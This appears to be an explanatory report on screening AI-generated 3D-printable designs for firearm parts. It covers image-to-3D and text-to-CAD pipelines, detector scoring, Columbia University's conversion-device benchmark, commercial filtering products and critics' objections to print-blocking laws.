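# Screening AI-generated designs for weapons and other dangerous objects

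## How an AI-made design becomes an object, and where it can be checked

A consumer 3D printer follows a digital file to build a solid object from thin layers of melted plastic. Most owners print figurines, replacement knobs and brackets, but the same machine can make firearm parts and other dangerous objects. People have argued about how to prevent that since 2013, when the American group Defense Distributed put the files for a plastic pistol online. One approach is screening, in which a person or a program examines a design before it is made and rejects it if it is dangerous. Generative AI complicates screening because anyone can now get a printable design by typing a sentence or uploading a photograph.

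*Printing Violence* (2025), a policy paper from the American gun-violence prevention group Everytown, says that a reliable entry-level 3D printer costs as little as $250 and that printing a firearm involves the same process as printing a figurine. A shelf bracket can therefore serve as an example of the process for both.

### From a photograph or a sentence to a shape

One way to copy a cracked bracket is to photograph it and give the picture to an image-to-3D model, an AI model that builds a 3D shape from one or a few pictures. Current systems have two main parts. An encoder learns to compress 3D shapes into a numerical code, and a second network, guided by the photograph, generates a new code that the system expands into a mesh, a digital surface made of small triangles.

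The photograph shows only one side of the bracket, so the model guesses the rest from patterns in its training data, sometimes wrongly. When a reviewer for the trade site 3DPrint.com tried *Meshy 7*, a commercial generator launched in August 2026, on a photograph of her dog, she got a good likeness, but the first attempt included a leash that the software had made up. *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how faithfully these models reproduce dangerous objects. The outputs usually had the right overall shape and proportions, but fine fitting surfaces often came out smoothed or imprecise. Fabbaloo's *Natural Language Mechanical Design* (2026) says that such tools suit organic forms like cats and dogs and fail on mechanical parts that need precise dimensions, which is too strong as a general rule. The models' outputs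 also have no absolute size, so the bracket's owner has to measure one feature of the old part and scale the whole mesh to match.

The other way starts from words. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes a short program for design software, and running the program produces the shape. Two common tools are OpenSCAD, a scripting language for solid objects, and CadQuery, a library for the Python programming language. A designer working by hand draws a rectangle and clicks an "extrude" button to give it thickness. *IndustryForge-27B* (2026) explains that in code, a single statement replaces the button. The bracket's program might define a plate, join a second plate to it at a right angle and subtract two cylinders for the screw holes. Each dimension can have a name, so the owner can change the hole diameter, run the program again and get a corrected part.

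*Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 600 designs of rising difficulty. GPT-5.2, the most accurate model on simple parts, failed to produce a valid shape in 11.1% of the easiest cases and 68% of the hardest, even with up to three retries. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the figures probably understate what is possible now. Letting the system inspect its own work also helps. *CRAFT* (Rafi, Jignasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that renders each draft from six directions, uses a vision model to look for faults and repairs the affected parts, for up to three rounds. *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had the language model write small programs to test the geometry as it worked. The best set-up met every requirement in 81% of loosely worded requests, but in only 62.5% of requests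 that specified details such as exact dimensions.

Ordinary users have begun to rely on this. NDTV's *Lost Coffee Grinder Lid?* reports that in August 2026 Austin Petersmith, a software executive, asked OpenAI's Codex to design a replacement for a missing lid and to find the dimensions itself. He had a file after about twenty minutes, and by his account the lid fitted the first time. One success reported on social media is weak evidence of reliability. Autodesk, which makes the professional design program Fusion, is more guarded about a connector that lets Anthropic's Claude operate Fusion directly. Its *How to Improve Your Fusion Workflow with the Claude Desktop Connector* recommends the connector for repetitive chores such as renaming components and exporting files, rather than for building complex models from scratch.

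### From the shape to the plastic

*Formalizing Linear Motion G-code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (He, Nandi and Pai, 2025) compares the rest of the path to a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. The design program corresponds to the source code. Design software converts it into a mesh. A slicer, the program that turns a mesh into movement instructions for a 3D printer, then cuts the mesh into horizontal layers. An object of height *H* printed in layers of height *h* needs *H*/*h* layers, rounded up, so a bracket 50 mm tall printed in 0.2 mm layers needs 250.

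For each layer, the slicer writes G-code, a language for controlling machines that dates from the 1960s. A typical line specifies where the nozzle should move, how fast, and what length of plastic filament to feed out on the way. The printer's built-in software carries out the lines one by one until the bracket is finished.

Each conversion discards information. The mesh no longer contains the named dimensions or the order of construction. It also only approximates curves, as *Needle in a Haystack* (2021) points out, so the bracket's round screw holes become many-sided polygons. G-code doesn't contain the surface either, only a very long list of straight movements. That list depends on the slicer, the printer and the settings, so two people can print brackets that look identical from quite different G-code.

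Inspectors can step in at any point along this path, with different material in front of them each time.

| Stage | What an inspector can examine | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Request in words | The object the user names and the purpose the user gives | The shape; the words may be vague or false |
| Photograph | The outward look of the object from one side | The back, the inside and the size |
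| Design program (code route only) | Exact dimensions, order of construction, sometimes names of parts | The intended use, unless the user stated it |
| Mesh in the slicer | The whole shape from every side, at its final size | The original words or picture; named dimensions |
| G-code | Every movement of the nozzle and the amount of plastic | The surface, which the inspector has to rebuild |
| Object on the printer | The physical thing, by camera or by hand | Time, since printing has already begun |

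The slicer is the most convenient of these places to check a shape. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*, a public test of detection methods, assumes access at that stage and calls it the easiest because the complete model is available there. A check on the G-code must first reconstruct the shape. He et al. showed one way to do this: they treat each plastic-laying movement as a small box, then sample points from all the boxes to get a rough copy of the object. They wanted to find printing faults, and their method covers only straight movements in flat layers of equal height, but it means that a printer that receives only G-code could still, in principle, check a shape.

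The idea of putting a check inside the printer is older than the AI tools. *C3PO* (2018) describes two versions. In one, a recognition program converts the G-code into images and blocks the job before printing starts if it recognizes a weapon. In the other, cameras film the object as it prints, and the program stops the job once its confidence that the object is a weapon is high enough. The camera version doesn't need access to the file, but it can't stop the job until part of the object has been printed.

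### Designs with no published original

Before these AI tools, a person without design skills who wanted to print a firearm part needed a file that somebody else had made. Everytown cites a 2023 study by Stefan Schaufelbühl and colleagues that found more than 1,000 distinct firearm design files in 2,100 places online. Reliance on published files helps screeners because investigators can collect the same files that users download. These files form a catalogue of known dangerous designs, and a program compares each new design against it.

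AI generation weakens the link between the catalogue and what people print. Mallis and colleagues stress that many geometrically different designs can satisfy the same prompt. Two requests for a bracket that holds a 20 cm shelf may produce brackets that differ in thickness, corner curve and hole placement, and neither has to match a published design. With the code route, every change to a named dimension also produces a new mesh.

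Photographs create another difficulty because an image-to-3D model can use them to copy a real object whose design file nobody ever shared. Liu and colleagues searched three general file-sharing sites for the 83 objects in their study, which included weapons, restricted keys and replica guns. They found a broadly similar design for 71 of them (85.54%) but an exact counterpart for only 35 (42.17%). The search is an imperfect measure of novelty because at least one of the sites blocks searches for certain firearm brands, and a design missing from general sites may still circulate in specialist communities.

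A program that looks for exact copies of known files will miss nearly everything AI produces, because the files are new. A program that compares shapes may still recognise an AI-made copy of a familiar object, because the copy resembles the original. Dangerous designs with unfamiliar shapes are harder to catch. Skilled people could always produce such designs, but AI tools may allow unskilled people to produce them too.

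### How to score a detector

A detector is a program that scores how likely a request, picture or design is to be dangerous. Someone chooses a threshold, and the detector blocks whatever scores above it. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous designs it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless designs it blocks. Many papers report recall instead, which is one minus the miss rate.

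An imaginary detector scores ten designs, four dangerous and six harmless. The dangerous ones score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. Among the harmless ones, a toy gun scores 0.80, the shelf bracket 0.50, and four household items 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.60, the detector misses one of the four dangerous designs, a miss rate of 25%, and blocks the toy gun, a false-alarm rate of one in six, or about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all four dangerous designs but also blocks the bracket, which doubles the false-alarm rate. Raising it to 0.85 lets both the bracket and the toy gun through but misses half the dangerous designs.

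Researchers often want one number that does not depend on the threshold, and the usual choice is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous design scores above a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUC = P(score of a dangerous design > score of a harmless design)

This example has 4 × 6 = 24 possible pairs. The dangerous design scores higher in 21 of them, since the toy gun scores higher than two dangerous designs and the bracket scores higher than one. The AUC is therefore 21/24, or 0.875. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

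The toy gun is a hard negative, a harmless object that looks much like a dangerous one. If a vase that scores 0.10 replaced it, the AUC would rise to 23/24, about 0.96, and the false-alarm rate at the 0.60 threshold would fall to zero, with no change to the detector. Any published score therefore depends heavily on which harmless objects the testers include.

A screening tool with a high AUC can also raise an unworkable number of false alarms, because harmless designs vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If a site receives a million harmless designs a year and blocks 1% of them, it wrongly turns away 10,000. Columbia University therefore sets much stricter goals for real use, with a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000 and a miss rate below 1 in 1,000.

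### Doing without a single detector

No detector is perfect, and there are two quite different ways to avoid resting everything on one.

Layered screening puts several checks at different stages, so a design missed by one may be stopped by another. The bracket's owner might pass a filter on the typed request, another on the photograph and a third on the finished mesh. The gain depends on whether the checks fail on different designs. Two detectors that each miss 25% of dangerous designs will together miss about 6% if their failures are unrelated, but still 25% if both miss the same designs. False alarms tend to add up, because a harmless design has to pass every filter.

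A detection-independent check applies whether or not any detector recognises the design as dangerous. A printing service might verify every customer's identity, or a school might let its printers run only designs that a teacher has approved. A dangerous shape can't avoid such a check just by being new. The drawback is that someone printing a bracket that no detector would flag also has to show identification or wait for approval.

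People who work on the problem fall into four groups. Some think that dangerous designs are recognisable, and that a detector with a good catalogue, placed where it can examine the whole shape, will stop most of them. Others doubt that anyone can tell from a shape whether a design is dangerous, since the same plain form may belong to a weapon or a kitchen appliance. A third group accepts that every detector will miss some designs and would use several, at stages from the first request to the finished mesh. The fourth would rely on safeguards that work even when nobody recognises the design, such as user verification and lists of approved files.

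## The case that dangerous designs can be recognised

The most detailed case for recognition comes from Columbia University's Geometry and the City Lab, which develops software for analysing digital shapes and is directed by the computer scientist Silvia Sellán. Its benchmark compares several kinds of detector on the same designs. The lab wrote for legislators, schools and manufacturers who are considering firearm-blocking software, have little technical background, and want to know whether such software can work at all. The lab's answer is that "the technology is there".

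The researchers used a decades-old geometric method and neural networks that they themselves call obsolete, and they ran everything on one MacBook Air. These tools identified the parts in the test almost without error. The lab argues that a working detector must therefore be well within reach of a company or government with more data and computing power, and that the remaining questions are how to standardise, govern and extend the technology.

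The test covered only conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic handgun fire automatically. Each detector had to decide whether a design was one of the known devices in the lab's catalogue, which is a much narrower question than whether it was any kind of weapon part. *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026) reports that Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, likened the idea to a phone app that identifies trees and flowers from photographs. That comparison leaves out deliberate disguise. Someone who wants an illegal part has a reason to alter the file until software no longer recognises it, so the lab tested its detectors on disguised devices.

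### Four ways to compare a design with a catalogue

**Exact file fingerprint.** The simplest detector checks whether a file is an exact copy of a known one. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 64 characters. The screener computes and stores the fingerprint of every file in the catalogue once, then checks each new file's fingerprint against the list. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, and different files practically never share one, so false alarms are almost impossible.

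However, any change to the file produces a completely different string, even if the shape stays the same. If someone opens the file for a shelf bracket in another program and saves it again, the printed bracket would be identical, but the file's fingerprint may no longer match.

**Geometric signature.** This detector describes the object's surface rather than the file. A program can use a mesh to compute a set of numbers called the surface's Laplace–Beltrami spectrum. Like a bell's overtones, these numbers depend on shape and stay the same when the object is moved.

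To see where the numbers come from, imagine assigning a value to every point on a surface, such as how far the point has moved at one instant of a vibration. The Laplace–Beltrami operator, written Δ, measures how much the values around each point differ on average from the value at the point itself. Applied to most patterns, it produces a different pattern. For certain special patterns, it gives back the same pattern multiplied by a constant:

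−Δf = λf

Here *f* is the pattern and the constant λ is its eigenvalue. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from smallest to largest. Patterns that vary slowly across the object have small eigenvalues, and patterns with fine ripples have large ones.

A sphere is a good example because a simple formula gives its eigenvalues. For a sphere of radius *r*, they are

λ = l(l + 1)/r², for l = 0, 1, 2, 3, ...

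The first eigenvalue is zero for every closed surface, so it doesn't help tell shapes apart. For a sphere of radius 1, the next three distinct eigenvalues are 2, 6 and 12. The eigenvalue 2 belongs to a simple pattern in which each point's value is its height above the equator, so the north pole has the value 1, the equator 0 and the south pole −1. The neighbouring values are lower around the north pole, higher around the south pole, and balanced at the equator. The operator therefore returns the same pattern with its sign reversed and its size doubled.

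On a sphere of radius 2, the corresponding eigenvalues are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. Each is a quarter of its earlier value because the same pattern now stretches over twice the distance, and eigenvalues shrink with the square of distance. The ratios are still 1 : 3 : 6, so a program that compares ratios will treat the two spheres as the same shape. A long thin rod has different ratios, about 1 : 4 : 9 for its first eigenvalues, because its slowest patterns run from end to end.

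Moving or turning an object leaves its spectrum unchanged, because the operator depends only on distances along the surface. Covering the same surface with different triangles changes the computed values only slightly. The program builds a large table of how each corner of the mesh connects to its neighbours, then uses standard mathematical software to extract the table's smallest eigenvalues. If these eigenvalues are close enough to those of a known device, the program reports a match. Columbia University's version compares each connected piece of a model separately, so harmless objects in the same file don't hide a device. The signature doesn't depend on size, so it can't distinguish a working part from an oversized display model.

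Different shapes can still share a spectrum, partly because distances along a surface don't fully determine how the surface sits in space. A left glove and its mirror image, the right glove, have the same distances and therefore the same spectrum. So do a hollow ball and a copy with one cap flipped inward to make a dent.

The other reason is that the spectrum contains only the eigenvalues, not the patterns that go with them. In 1992 Carolyn Gordon, David Webb and Scott Wolpert proved that two flat drums with different outlines can have the same overtones. In the best-known pair, both drums consist of seven copies of the same triangle, arranged differently. Cutting up any vibration of one drum and reassembling the pieces gives a vibration of the other with the same eigenvalue.

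The detector would wrongly block a harmless object that had the same spectrum as a conversion device. Exact matches are rare, but near matches matter more in practice because a program compares only a limited number of approximate values.

**Neural network on surface points.** Columbia University's third detector uses PointNet, a neural network that works on a cloud of points. The program scatters points across the surface and records three coordinates for each. The network then uses the same calculations to turn each point's coordinates into a longer list of numbers. For each position in that list, it keeps only the largest number that any point produced, so the order of the points doesn't matter. Further calculations turn the combined list into a score.

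The network learns during training which features identify a conversion device. Software adjusts the network's calculations whenever it scores a device too low or a harmless object too high. Turning an object changes its coordinates, so the researchers had to train the network to ignore orientation, whereas the geometric signature ignores it automatically.

**Neural network on rendered views.** The last detector renders the design from many camera angles, runs the pictures through a neural network of the kind that classifies ordinary photographs, and combines the results into one decision. It needs several angles because a single one can mislead. For example, a mug looks like a plain cylinder when the handle is on the far side.

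### The test on 28 devices

The lab started with the files for 28 conversion devices and altered them in ways that left the parts printable, such as changing the object's position, slightly disturbing its surface or reorganising the file. This produced about 9,200 dangerous shapes, or roughly 330 per device. The collection also had about 4,400 harmless shapes, a mixture of scanned everyday objects and mechanical parts.

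The researchers set aside about 5,000 shapes for testing, 1,000 harmless and roughly 4,000 dangerous, and used the rest for training. All the published scores come from the test shapes.

| Detector | AUC | Time per file |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric signature | 1.0000 | 107 ms |
| Neural network on rendered views | 0.9989 | 119 ms |
| Neural network on surface points | 0.9938 | 46 ms |
| Exact file fingerprint | 0.50 | 1 ms |

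The AUC compares every dangerous design with every harmless one, which makes about four million pairs in this test. Before rounding, the geometric signature's AUC was 0.99999809, so it ranked only about eight pairs in the wrong order. By the same arithmetic, the network that used rendered views got about 4,400 pairs wrong, and the network that used surface points got about 25,000 wrong.

At the threshold set for use, the geometric signature flagged none of the 1,000 harmless shapes and missed two of the roughly 4,000 dangerous ones (about 0.05%). All three shape-based detectors were at least about 99% accurate against each type of disguise.

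The file fingerprint did no better than chance because it returns "no match" for both a disguised device and a harmless object. Nearly every pair is therefore a tie, which counts as half. Columbia University calls this method the industry's status quo. If that is right, printer makers and file-sharing sites could greatly improve their screening with existing methods.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. At 107 milliseconds per file, one laptop could check a million designs in about 30 hours. A user who waits several seconds for a slicer to prepare a print wouldn't notice the extra tenth of a second.

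The oldest shape-based method beat both neural networks, partly because several of the disguises changed only things that its geometric signature ignores by construction, such as the object's position and the arrangement of its triangles. Its success against those disguises was expected from the mathematics, though it does confirm that the program works. The absence of false alarms is more informative, because the mathematics does not guarantee that a thousand household objects and machine parts will all have spectra unlike those of 28 conversion devices.

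### Where the result depends on the lab's assumptions

The lab acknowledges that the detectors' most important limit is their catalogue. They recognise known devices and disguised versions of them, but they will miss a new design. The lab expects this to be the most likely way to evade a detector in practice. Catching such a design would require function-based screening, which judges a design by what it could do rather than what it resembles, and none of the four detectors attempts that.

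AI-made copies of known devices fall between disguises and new designs. All the disguises in the benchmark started from the original file, whereas an image-to-3D model estimates the shape of any side the image doesn't show and often smooths fine surfaces. The geometric signature may still recognise these copies, because the smallest eigenvalues depend mainly on overall shape and only weakly on fine detail. However, the lab reports no test on such copies, so its near-perfect scores can't be assumed to apply to them.

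The lab is also confident that its methods will extend to other regulated parts. It chose conversion devices because they were the best-represented class in its data, and it sees no reason why the methods would behave differently on other classes once someone adds the data. The methods are general, since nothing in the Laplace–Beltrami spectrum is specific to firearms. But accuracy also depends on how many harmless objects resemble the part, which may vary considerably. A detector for a plain component could raise constant false alarms even if one for a distinctive component did well.

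The lab is similarly confident about error rates. It says that guaranteeing its strict targets for real use would require a collection 10 to 100 times larger, because 1,000 harmless shapes are too few to establish such a low false-alarm rate. The researchers have "no doubt" that modest university computing resources would be enough. They used a laptop because they didn't want to copy files of real conversion devices to a shared server. That was sensible, but it means they haven't yet shown that the targets can be met.

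The same concern for safety makes the result hard to check. The lab has published its code but keeps the device files private because they are designs for illegal parts. Outsiders can run the programs on other shapes, but they can't repeat the reported measurement on the same 28 devices. The lab lists the lack of a shared, controlled collection as an obstacle, because other groups need one to train and check their own detectors. Independent checks would also be valuable because one of the lab's sponsors, Meshy, sells an image-to-3D generator and so has an interest in whether governments believe that screening works.

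A determined attacker might also evade screening more often than the disguises in the test did, because those disguises were general-purpose and an attacker can tailor changes to the weaknesses of a particular neural network. In *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, Ji combined several defences for networks that classify surface points, and average accuracy under various deliberate attacks was still only 83.45%. That work covered point-cloud recognition in general rather than firearm parts, so the figure doesn't predict accuracy on conversion devices. It does suggest that it is easier to make a network resist ordinary alterations than alterations by an expert.

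The Association of 3D Printing backs the New York and California measures, but Lieb quotes its executive chairman, Bill Decker, as expecting them to fail because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. The benchmark is a good reply to the first objection for common alterations to known devices. Better recognition wouldn't solve the second problem, because a detector has no effect on a printer that doesn't run it.

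### Experiments from 2018

Columbia University also claims that the technology has existed for a long time. Two image-based projects by researchers at Syracuse University and the University at Buffalo give that claim some support, although their tests were easier than they look.

*C3PO* started with 22 printable models in ten classes, including pistols, revolvers, toy guns, cups and horses. It turned the models to many orientations and used the printer code to draw each one's projection on three perpendicular planes, producing 62,200 images. It then trained a small convolutional neural network, a type of network designed for images, to name the class. The network classified 92.1% of the test images correctly from one projection and 93.6% from all three. The two extra projections improved its accuracy even though people generally couldn't recognise the object in them.

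These percentages somewhat understate the network's usefulness for screening, because it had to choose among ten classes. Calling a pistol a revolver counted as an error, although a filter would block both. But the percentages also greatly overstate its usefulness, because the researchers split the images randomly between training and testing. The test images therefore showed the same 22 models that the network had already seen from other angles, and we can learn little from the experiment about how the network would handle a pistol that wasn't among them.

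The team also tested the camera version, with a simulated picture every five layers. Of the two networks, the one that did better at the highest confidence threshold was right only 14.6% of the time when the threshold was 0.1, stopping after about 19 pictures on average. With the threshold at 0.7, it stopped after about 71 pictures and was right 78.4% of the time. An average print in the collection produced about 100 pictures, so the printer would have completed most of the object before the program reached its more reliable decision. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to stop a weapon early.

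Li, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*, reported a higher accuracy of 98.16% in a companion project. They used 61,340 images from 30 models, each image only 28 by 28 pixels. But they first removed by hand the images that people couldn't recognise or that were mostly blank. The 98.16% is best read as accuracy on favourable images, because a real printer has to handle whatever orientation the user chooses, with nobody to remove the difficult views.

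Neither project's accuracy can be compared directly with the AUC of 0.9989 for Columbia University's network on rendered views, because the measures and the collections differ. The early work shows that a program can get useful pictures of an object from printer code alone, without the mesh that Columbia's detectors need.

### Commercial products

Companies have made similar claims for years. An early example is the Danish firm Create It REAL, the subject of Vice's *New Software Will Prevent You From Accidentally Printing a Gun*. The firm's software compared each component a user wanted to print with a database of possible firearm parts, and printer makers could choose to block matches. Flagg3D offered a similar service to file-sharing sites and printing companies. According to DEVELOP3D's *New AI platform launched to detect ‘3D printed gun’ designs*, Flagg3D's makers claimed it could scan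 large collections, check new designs as they arrived and find designs related to known gun parts as well as the parts themselves.

3D GUN'T, from the Spanish software company Print&Go, has attracted more official attention than any other screening product. According to 3DPrint.com's *Daring AM*, the software compares each design with a database of firearm components and blocks the print if it finds a match. It also uses AI to look for new or modified gun designs. Software inside the printer applies the same block when the machine is offline or the file is on a USB stick, and a camera can stop a job if a firearm shape appears during printing. The system keeps a record of every job, which investigators could examine.

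In March 2025 Alvin Bragg (2025), the Manhattan District Attorney, urged the Chinese printer maker Creality in a letter to adopt features like these. He claimed less for them than the vendor did, saying that the AI *attempts* to recognise the shapes of common gun parts and that the program blocks prints only for users who have opted in. He asked Creality to make such protection the default. An optional filter may help a school supervise its students, but it does little to stop an owner who intends to print a weapon.

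Print&Go claims that 3D GUN'T recognises new gun designs, which Columbia University says its own detectors can't do. That claim needs strong evidence, but the product announcement gives neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate, and no outside group appears to have published a test. The camera feature needs separate evidence, because the C3PO program reached its more reliable decisions late in the print.

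In another project, 3DPrinterOS, a company that manages printers over the internet, and Montclair State University in New Jersey plan to identify firearm components from "unique design signatures". Fabbaloo's *3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University Partner to Detect 3D Printed Gun Parts* noted that the partners had revealed little about how this would work, and guessed that they would train an AI on a collection of gun parts. "Unique design signatures" could equally describe a method like the Laplace–Beltrami signature or something much simpler.

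Physna, an Ohio company that sells geometric search, makes the boldest claim about readiness. Lieb quotes Julian Chultarsky, a technical account manager there, who calls the technology mature, already deployed and ready for this problem. His claim fits Columbia University's finding that simple geometric methods work well on known devices, although Physna could profit from a screening requirement. Regulators also can't tell from the tool's existing use how often it would miss a disguised firearm part or block a harmless part.

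At least one large file-sharing site already screens for weapons. ABC News (2025) reported in July that Thingiverse had begun using automated technology to find and remove files for 3D-printed firearms, following discussions with the Manhattan District Attorney's office. In Tom's Hardware's *3D printing companies turn to AI to block production of ghost guns*, a Thingiverse executive explains that the site bans functional firearms and critical gun parts but allows costume props, airsoft models and toy replicas. These permitted items are hard negatives, and they are common on a site for hobbyists. Thingiverse's detector therefore has a harder task than the one in Columbia University's test, because it must distinguish working guns from good imitations rather than conversion devices from ordinary household objects and machine parts.

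## The case that a shape does not reveal its purpose

In early 2026, bills in New York and Washington State proposed requiring every 3D printer sold there to block the printing of gun parts. Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who know the machines well, including Michael Weinberg, a board member of the Open Source Hardware Association who had worked on the problem while overseeing trust and safety at a large 3D printing service. Adafruit Industries, an open-source hardware company, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also criticized the bills. Weinberg accepts gun control as legitimate and argues only that this form of it won't work.

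The critics make three independent claims. The first is that many weapon parts have the same shape as ordinary parts, so a program can't tell them apart. The second is that a small change to a known design can hide it from a program that compares designs with a catalogue. The third is that people can remove a check from a machine they own.

### Parts that look alike

Engineering software can predict where years of use will stress a spring, but Weinberg points out that it can't determine whether the spring belongs in a door, a shock absorber or a catapult. Similarly, he says a gun's safety switch, "devoid of other context", looks a lot like a switch for a door.

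Adafruit wrote in a statement quoted in 3D Printing Industry's *Adafruit Warns of Flaws in the New Firearm Screening Bills*, "You cannot reliably detect firearms from geometry alone." The company expects a filter to mistakenly block objects such as pipes, brackets, wheelchair parts and prosthetics. In Gizmodo's *Adafruit Warns New Ghost Gun Laws Could Have Unintended Consequences*, Adafruit's Phillip Torrone says that a detector would have to find every possible firearm component without flagging any of the millions of legitimate shapes that resemble one.

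The argument is conclusive when two parts are identical. Suppose 10,000 people print the same plain tube in a year and one of them wants it for a weapon. A program that examines only the mesh must give all 10,000 tubes the same score, so it can block all of them or none. Its AUC on these tubes is 0.5, no better than guessing. More training data and faster computers wouldn't help, because nothing in the file shows which tube is meant for a weapon.

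Many of the critics' examples involve resemblance, though, which is a weaker problem. A toy pistol looks like a real one, but the two meshes differ, and a program can measure differences that a person would overlook. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that a wall hanger might resemble a conversion device. Columbia University's geometric signature, which is designed to detect those devices, raised no false alarms. This is only modest evidence against Mir's example, because the lab didn't pick look-alikes for its harmless objects. Liu and colleagues found that detectors make more mistakes on look-alikes.

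The argument is therefore stronger for some parts than for others. It is strong for tubes, brackets, springs and switches, and weaker for a part with a distinctive shape that few household objects share. Legislators are mostly interested in a short list of parts. An analysis by the California Senate Committee on Public Safety (2026) describes a bill, AB 2047, that would block complete firearms, finished or nearly finished frames and receivers (the body that holds a gun's working mechanism), and any part for turning a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. A loose spring or safety switch is in none of these categories, so a filter would not need to detect one, although it might still block one by mistake.

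The legal definitions also give the critics some support. California counts an unfinished article as a receiver part if a seller markets it for that use, and a conversion part must be "designed and intended" for conversion. A mesh doesn't record marketing or intention, so two identical files could have different legal statuses.

Weinberg's qualification "devoid of other context" matters because some screeners do have context. An AI service receives the user's words or photograph before it produces any shape, and a request that names a weapon makes the shape's purpose clear. However, services have made little use of this context. When Liu and colleagues sent pictures of weapons and other restricted objects to commercial image-to-3D services, only three requests (0.28%) triggered a moderation flag.

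Weinberg also says that no software can tell a gun part from a hinge. It still seems true that no program can judge every part, but narrower programs exist, such as the *C3PO* network and Columbia University's detectors.

His experience at the printing service deserves weight because a company that receives the file and prints the part itself is much better placed to screen than a machine in someone's home. Even so, he concludes that accurate identification is "incredibly hard". He gives no figures from that work, so readers can't tell how often his team misjudged parts or which kinds it misjudged most.

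Adafruit concludes that the law should target people who deliberately make illegal weapons. It proposes replacing file scanning with warnings at the point of sale and requiring an independent feasibility study. To support the view that shapes are ambiguous, 3D Printing Industry cites a federal prosecutor, Todd Greenberg, who said that a ghost-gun defendant had obtained his drill press, milling tools and 3D printer legally. His remark shows that people can make illegal guns with lawful tools, but it has little bearing on whether a program can recognise a part.

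### Small changes to a known design

Weinberg calls catalogue matching "incredibly fragile", whether the program compares file fingerprints or geometry. He is right about exact fingerprints, which did no better than chance against Columbia University's disguised devices, but he is too quick to say the same of geometry.

Unlike a fingerprint, a good measure of shape changes only slightly when the design does. The program calculates a distance *d* between the new design and a known one, and reports a match if

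d ≤ t

where *t* is the tolerance that the screener has chosen. A slightly altered copy has a small *d* and still matches. To escape, someone must change the shape by more than *t* and still end up with a part that works.

The screener can't make the tolerance too large, because it would then block harmless objects that resemble the known design. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the nearest common household object is 10 units from a distinctive weapon part but only 0.1 units from a plain one. A tolerance of 5 around the distinctive part would catch quite large alterations without blocking anything harmless. The tolerance around the plain part would have to stay below 0.1, so a trivial alteration would evade it. Matching is therefore easiest to evade for the parts that look most like ordinary objects.

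EFF's *Stop New York's Attack on 3D Printing* (2026) predicts that "fuzzy AI interpretation" would sharply increase the share of lawful prints that a filter blocks. That is probably true for plain parts, but the Columbia results suggest it is not true for conversion devices.

However, the Columbia test leaves out a common kind of change. It disguised 28 files by altering them automatically, but people who share gun designs also rework each other's models by hand. Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism and technology at the Royal Military College of Canada, writes in *Blocking the Blueprint* (2024) that many of the designs in circulation are such "remixes", with slight changes to structure or components, and that these can easily evade a detector that relies only on a database. This claim is not about any particular shape method. Some remixes would probably stay within a detector's tolerance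 and others wouldn't, but the Columbia test doesn't measure how many.

He says that more than 2,100 different plans for printed firearms were found between 2021 and 2023, about twice the figure that Everytown cites, possibly from the same study. With either figure, someone would have to keep adding to the catalogue. Veilleux-Lepage suggests training a program on features that gun parts share, so that it depends less on a fixed list. The program would then have to distinguish gun parts from all the ordinary objects with those features.

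EFF goes further and says that no list could be complete. It argues that a banknote has one specific design, whereas an unlimited number of designs could perform a firearm's few simple mechanical functions. This is a good argument against any promise to block all guns, but a weaker one against AB 2047, which sets a minimum standard of detecting files that people commonly share on internet forums and modified versions of them.

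It is unclear whether products can meet even that standard. The California committee's staff found no existing performance standards for such detectors. They advised legislators to expect some false alarms and misses no matter how good the software becomes.

### Checks that the owner can remove

Desktop 3D printers descend from open-source designs, and Weinberg says their owners expect to be able to modify them, so no law can ensure that a check stays in the machine. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) compares the proposal to digital rights management, the software locks that publishers use to stop people copying films and books. Both are meant to prevent a general-purpose computer from doing one specific thing.

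Supporters of print blocking often point to banknotes as a case where this works. Veilleux-Lepage explains that Photoshop will not open or print images of banknotes, and that most modern photocopiers stop when they detect a pattern of small coloured circles on the note. Weinberg replies that a few companies dominate the market for paper printers and actively try to stop users from modifying them, while neither is true of 3D printing.

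Banknotes also differ from guns in that issuers print the circles so that machines will recognise the notes. Someone who designs an illegal gun has no reason to add such a mark, and Veilleux-Lepage himself thinks that adding similar marks to 3D printing files is unlikely to be effective. The success of banknote detection is therefore weak evidence that a program can recognise a gun from its shape.

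Weinberg and EFF also argue that printers are too weak to run a check. Weinberg compares requiring powerful enough chips to requiring jet engines on all bikes. EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) describes a simple rectangular part whose G-code ran to 173,490 lines, and says that many printers could not turn such a file back into a 3D model. Neither critic measures how much computing a check would need. Columbia University's detectors ran quickly on a laptop, so the objection is weak for a check in the slicer, which usually runs on an ordinary computer. It may well hold for a cheap printer that receives only G-code. In that case, EFF expects manufacturers to tie their printers to one approved slicer or to upload every job to a remote server, which raises separate privacy questions.

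None of this applies in the same way to an AI service. The company runs the model on its own computers and can check a finished mesh before the customer downloads it, so the customer can't remove the check. A printing company is in the same position, and a school that manages its own printers comes close.

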